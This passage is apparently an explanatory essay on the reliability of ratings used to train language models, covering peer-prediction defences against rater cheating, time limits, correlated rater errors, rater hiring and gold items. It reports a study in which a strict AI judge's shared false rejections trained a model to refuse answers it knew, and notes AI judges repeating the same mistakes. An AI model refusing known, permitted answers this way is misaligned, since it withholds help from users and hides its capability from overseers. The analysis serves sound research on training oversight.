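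The score falls exactly to zero only if the company's AI gives the same answers as the raters' AI. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets with five kinds of language model and found that it could detect simple cheating, such as copying some answers and guessing others. It may fail against raters who work out their own answer and combine it with the AI's in a more complicated way.

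Raters can cheat without an AI. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) describes workers who agree to answer one way on odd-numbered tasks and the other way on even-numbered ones. By the same arithmetic, they would score 0.50 without reading anything, though a company can prevent this by shuffling the task numbers. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) adapts the bonus and penalty to raters who choose between two answers. Each rater needs to judge only one pair, and if all raters follow the same strategy, they earn the most by answering honestly.

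Even if nobody cheats, peer prediction rewards raters for reporting what other raters also report, so a rater who correctly flags an error that everyone else missed loses points. The method is therefore better for preventing careless work than for finding rare errors.

### Minutes for each judgment

Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters judged about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes, while Cobo's guideline-based statistical review took about 41 minutes to write, not counting the time to read the paper. A checklist that adds one minute to each task therefore lengthens the raters' work by about 40% and the statistician's by less than 2%. This makes long checklists harder to justify for raters, unless the company uses them only on answers that seem likely to contain an error.

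Time limits can also make bonuses and training useless. The passages in Wen's reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read one, but raters had only three minutes. They could search for the relevant part, but they couldn't have checked everything, whatever the bonus.

Short tasks make it easier to get several opinions. A second fact-check takes a few more minutes of an online worker's time, while a second statistical review takes about an hour of a specialist's.

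### False alarms enter training too

When reviewers ask for a missing detail, authors may ignore them, as often happened in the trials of CONSORT reminders. A rating enters the training data without an author having to act on it, so a better rating is more likely to have an effect. This strengthens the case for any intervention that helps raters tell good answers from bad.

Ratings train the model directly, so a false alarm teaches it to avoid a good answer. Editors can dismiss a mistaken objection, and bug bounty staff can reject an invalid report, but companies collect too many ratings for someone to reconsider each one. Urging raters to be suspicious, or giving them a devil's advocate who objects to everything, is therefore riskier than it is in reviewing or bug hunting.

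The harm that wrong ratings do depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a company collects 1,000 comparisons between a right and a wrong answer, 100 for each of ten kinds of question, and raters pick the wrong answer in 100 of them. The mistakes could be spread evenly across the ten kinds, or they could all be in one kind, such as questions whose right answer sounds implausible.

| | Mistakes at random | Mistakes shared |
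|---|---|---|
| Raters' overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Right answer wins, on each of nine kinds of question | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Right answer wins, on the tenth kind | 90 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| The tenth kind, after a majority vote of five raters | about 99 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

In the first case, raters pick the right answer far more often than the wrong one on every kind of question, so the reward model learns to give right answers higher scores. In the second, it learns to prefer wrong answers on the tenth kind, and more ratings will only strengthen that preference. A company that looked only at its raters' accuracy couldn't tell the two cases apart.

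In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found this difference when they used AI judges to train small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One judge, set to be strict, rejected 11 of a model's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. It still knew most of them, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of those it had refused.

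Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by changing only those 12 verdicts, out of 750 training questions. With a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, the model refused to answer 5% of the former-capital questions when the grader had accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it had rejected them all. At the same strictness, two of the four AI judges they compared led the model to refuse about 40% of these questions, while an equal number of random rejections led it to refuse only 4–5%.

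Isolated mistakes in the other direction, where a judge rewarded a wrong answer, also did little wider damage, as the model mostly memorized the answer for that one question. These experiments involved small models, AI judges and one kind of task, so the exact figures probably wouldn't hold for people rating a large model. But they show how a few false alarms with a common theme can spoil a whole category of answers, and neither accuracy nor the overall refusal rate revealed the loss.

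### How alike are raters' mistakes?

Few studies measure directly how often human raters miss the same errors, but the limited gain from pooling votes in the DeepMind fact-checking study suggests considerable overlap. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how quickly such overlap uses up the benefit of extra raters. If the correlation between any two raters' mistakes is ρ, the average of n raters is worth as much as the average of

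n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, five raters are worth about 2.3 independent raters, 20 are worth about 3.0, and no number of them is worth more than 3.4.

There is more evidence on AI raters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that their errors were substantially correlated, especially among the more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote of five judges didn't protect Yue and Vance's models either, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers.

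Human raters may share these errors if they consult the same AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of online workers used language models for writing tasks. Workers may use them less often when they only have to choose the better of two answers, but the estimate predates much of the growth in AI use.

Pooling independent judgments may be better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024), people marked objects in aerial or satellite images. A majority vote among people who worked separately produced fewer false alarms than having others check one person's marks one after another, but it didn't reduce the number of objects missed. This may be because people wrongly mark different things but overlook the same faint objects.

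### How developers choose and check raters

Public accounts of how companies select raters suggest that some of this similarity is deliberate. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates ranked answers and wrote their own responses to sensitive requests. OpenAI generally turned down those who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. A 2019 project gave raters written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made.

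Selecting raters who agree with the researchers makes sense if the researchers want raters to apply their standards, and it also screens out careless people. But a candidate who notices something the researchers missed will look like a poor rater, so the researchers may end up hiring people who share their blind spots.

Checks after hiring seem less systematic. Liu and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, wrote in 2025 that the current system relied on an honor code or laborious checks by experts. Companies may have since improved their methods without publishing them. Weak screening can be expensive. In the language study *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers discarded the work of 23 of their 41 online workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from about $41 to $93.

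### Why raters may be easier to improve

The strongest reason for optimism about raters is that companies can experiment on them quickly. In the *BMJ* training trial, months passed between test papers. Jain and colleagues divided a pool of raters into ten groups, each with about 80 active members, and collected an average of 185 hours of ratings per experiment in three days. A company that already employs raters could give a new checklist to a random half of them on Monday and have a result by the end of the week.

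Gold items also let a company tell raters immediately when they make a mistake, while a journal reviewer may never learn which errors they missed. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested gold items that workers knew about and received feedback on, in labeling tasks where effort could vary. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterward kept quality higher than doing either alone. Warnings and bonuses improved it further. If gold items can be used to train raters as well as test them, it matters less that raters recognize them.

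This argument is convincing for errors that a company already knows about. To catch other errors, the company would have to keep finding out what its raters miss, for instance by paying specialists to spend an hour checking each of a small random sample of approved answers from its newest model. The errors the specialists found could become the next gold items. Raters would then practice on mistakes they had recently missed, and the company would learn which mistakes its training was beginning to favor.
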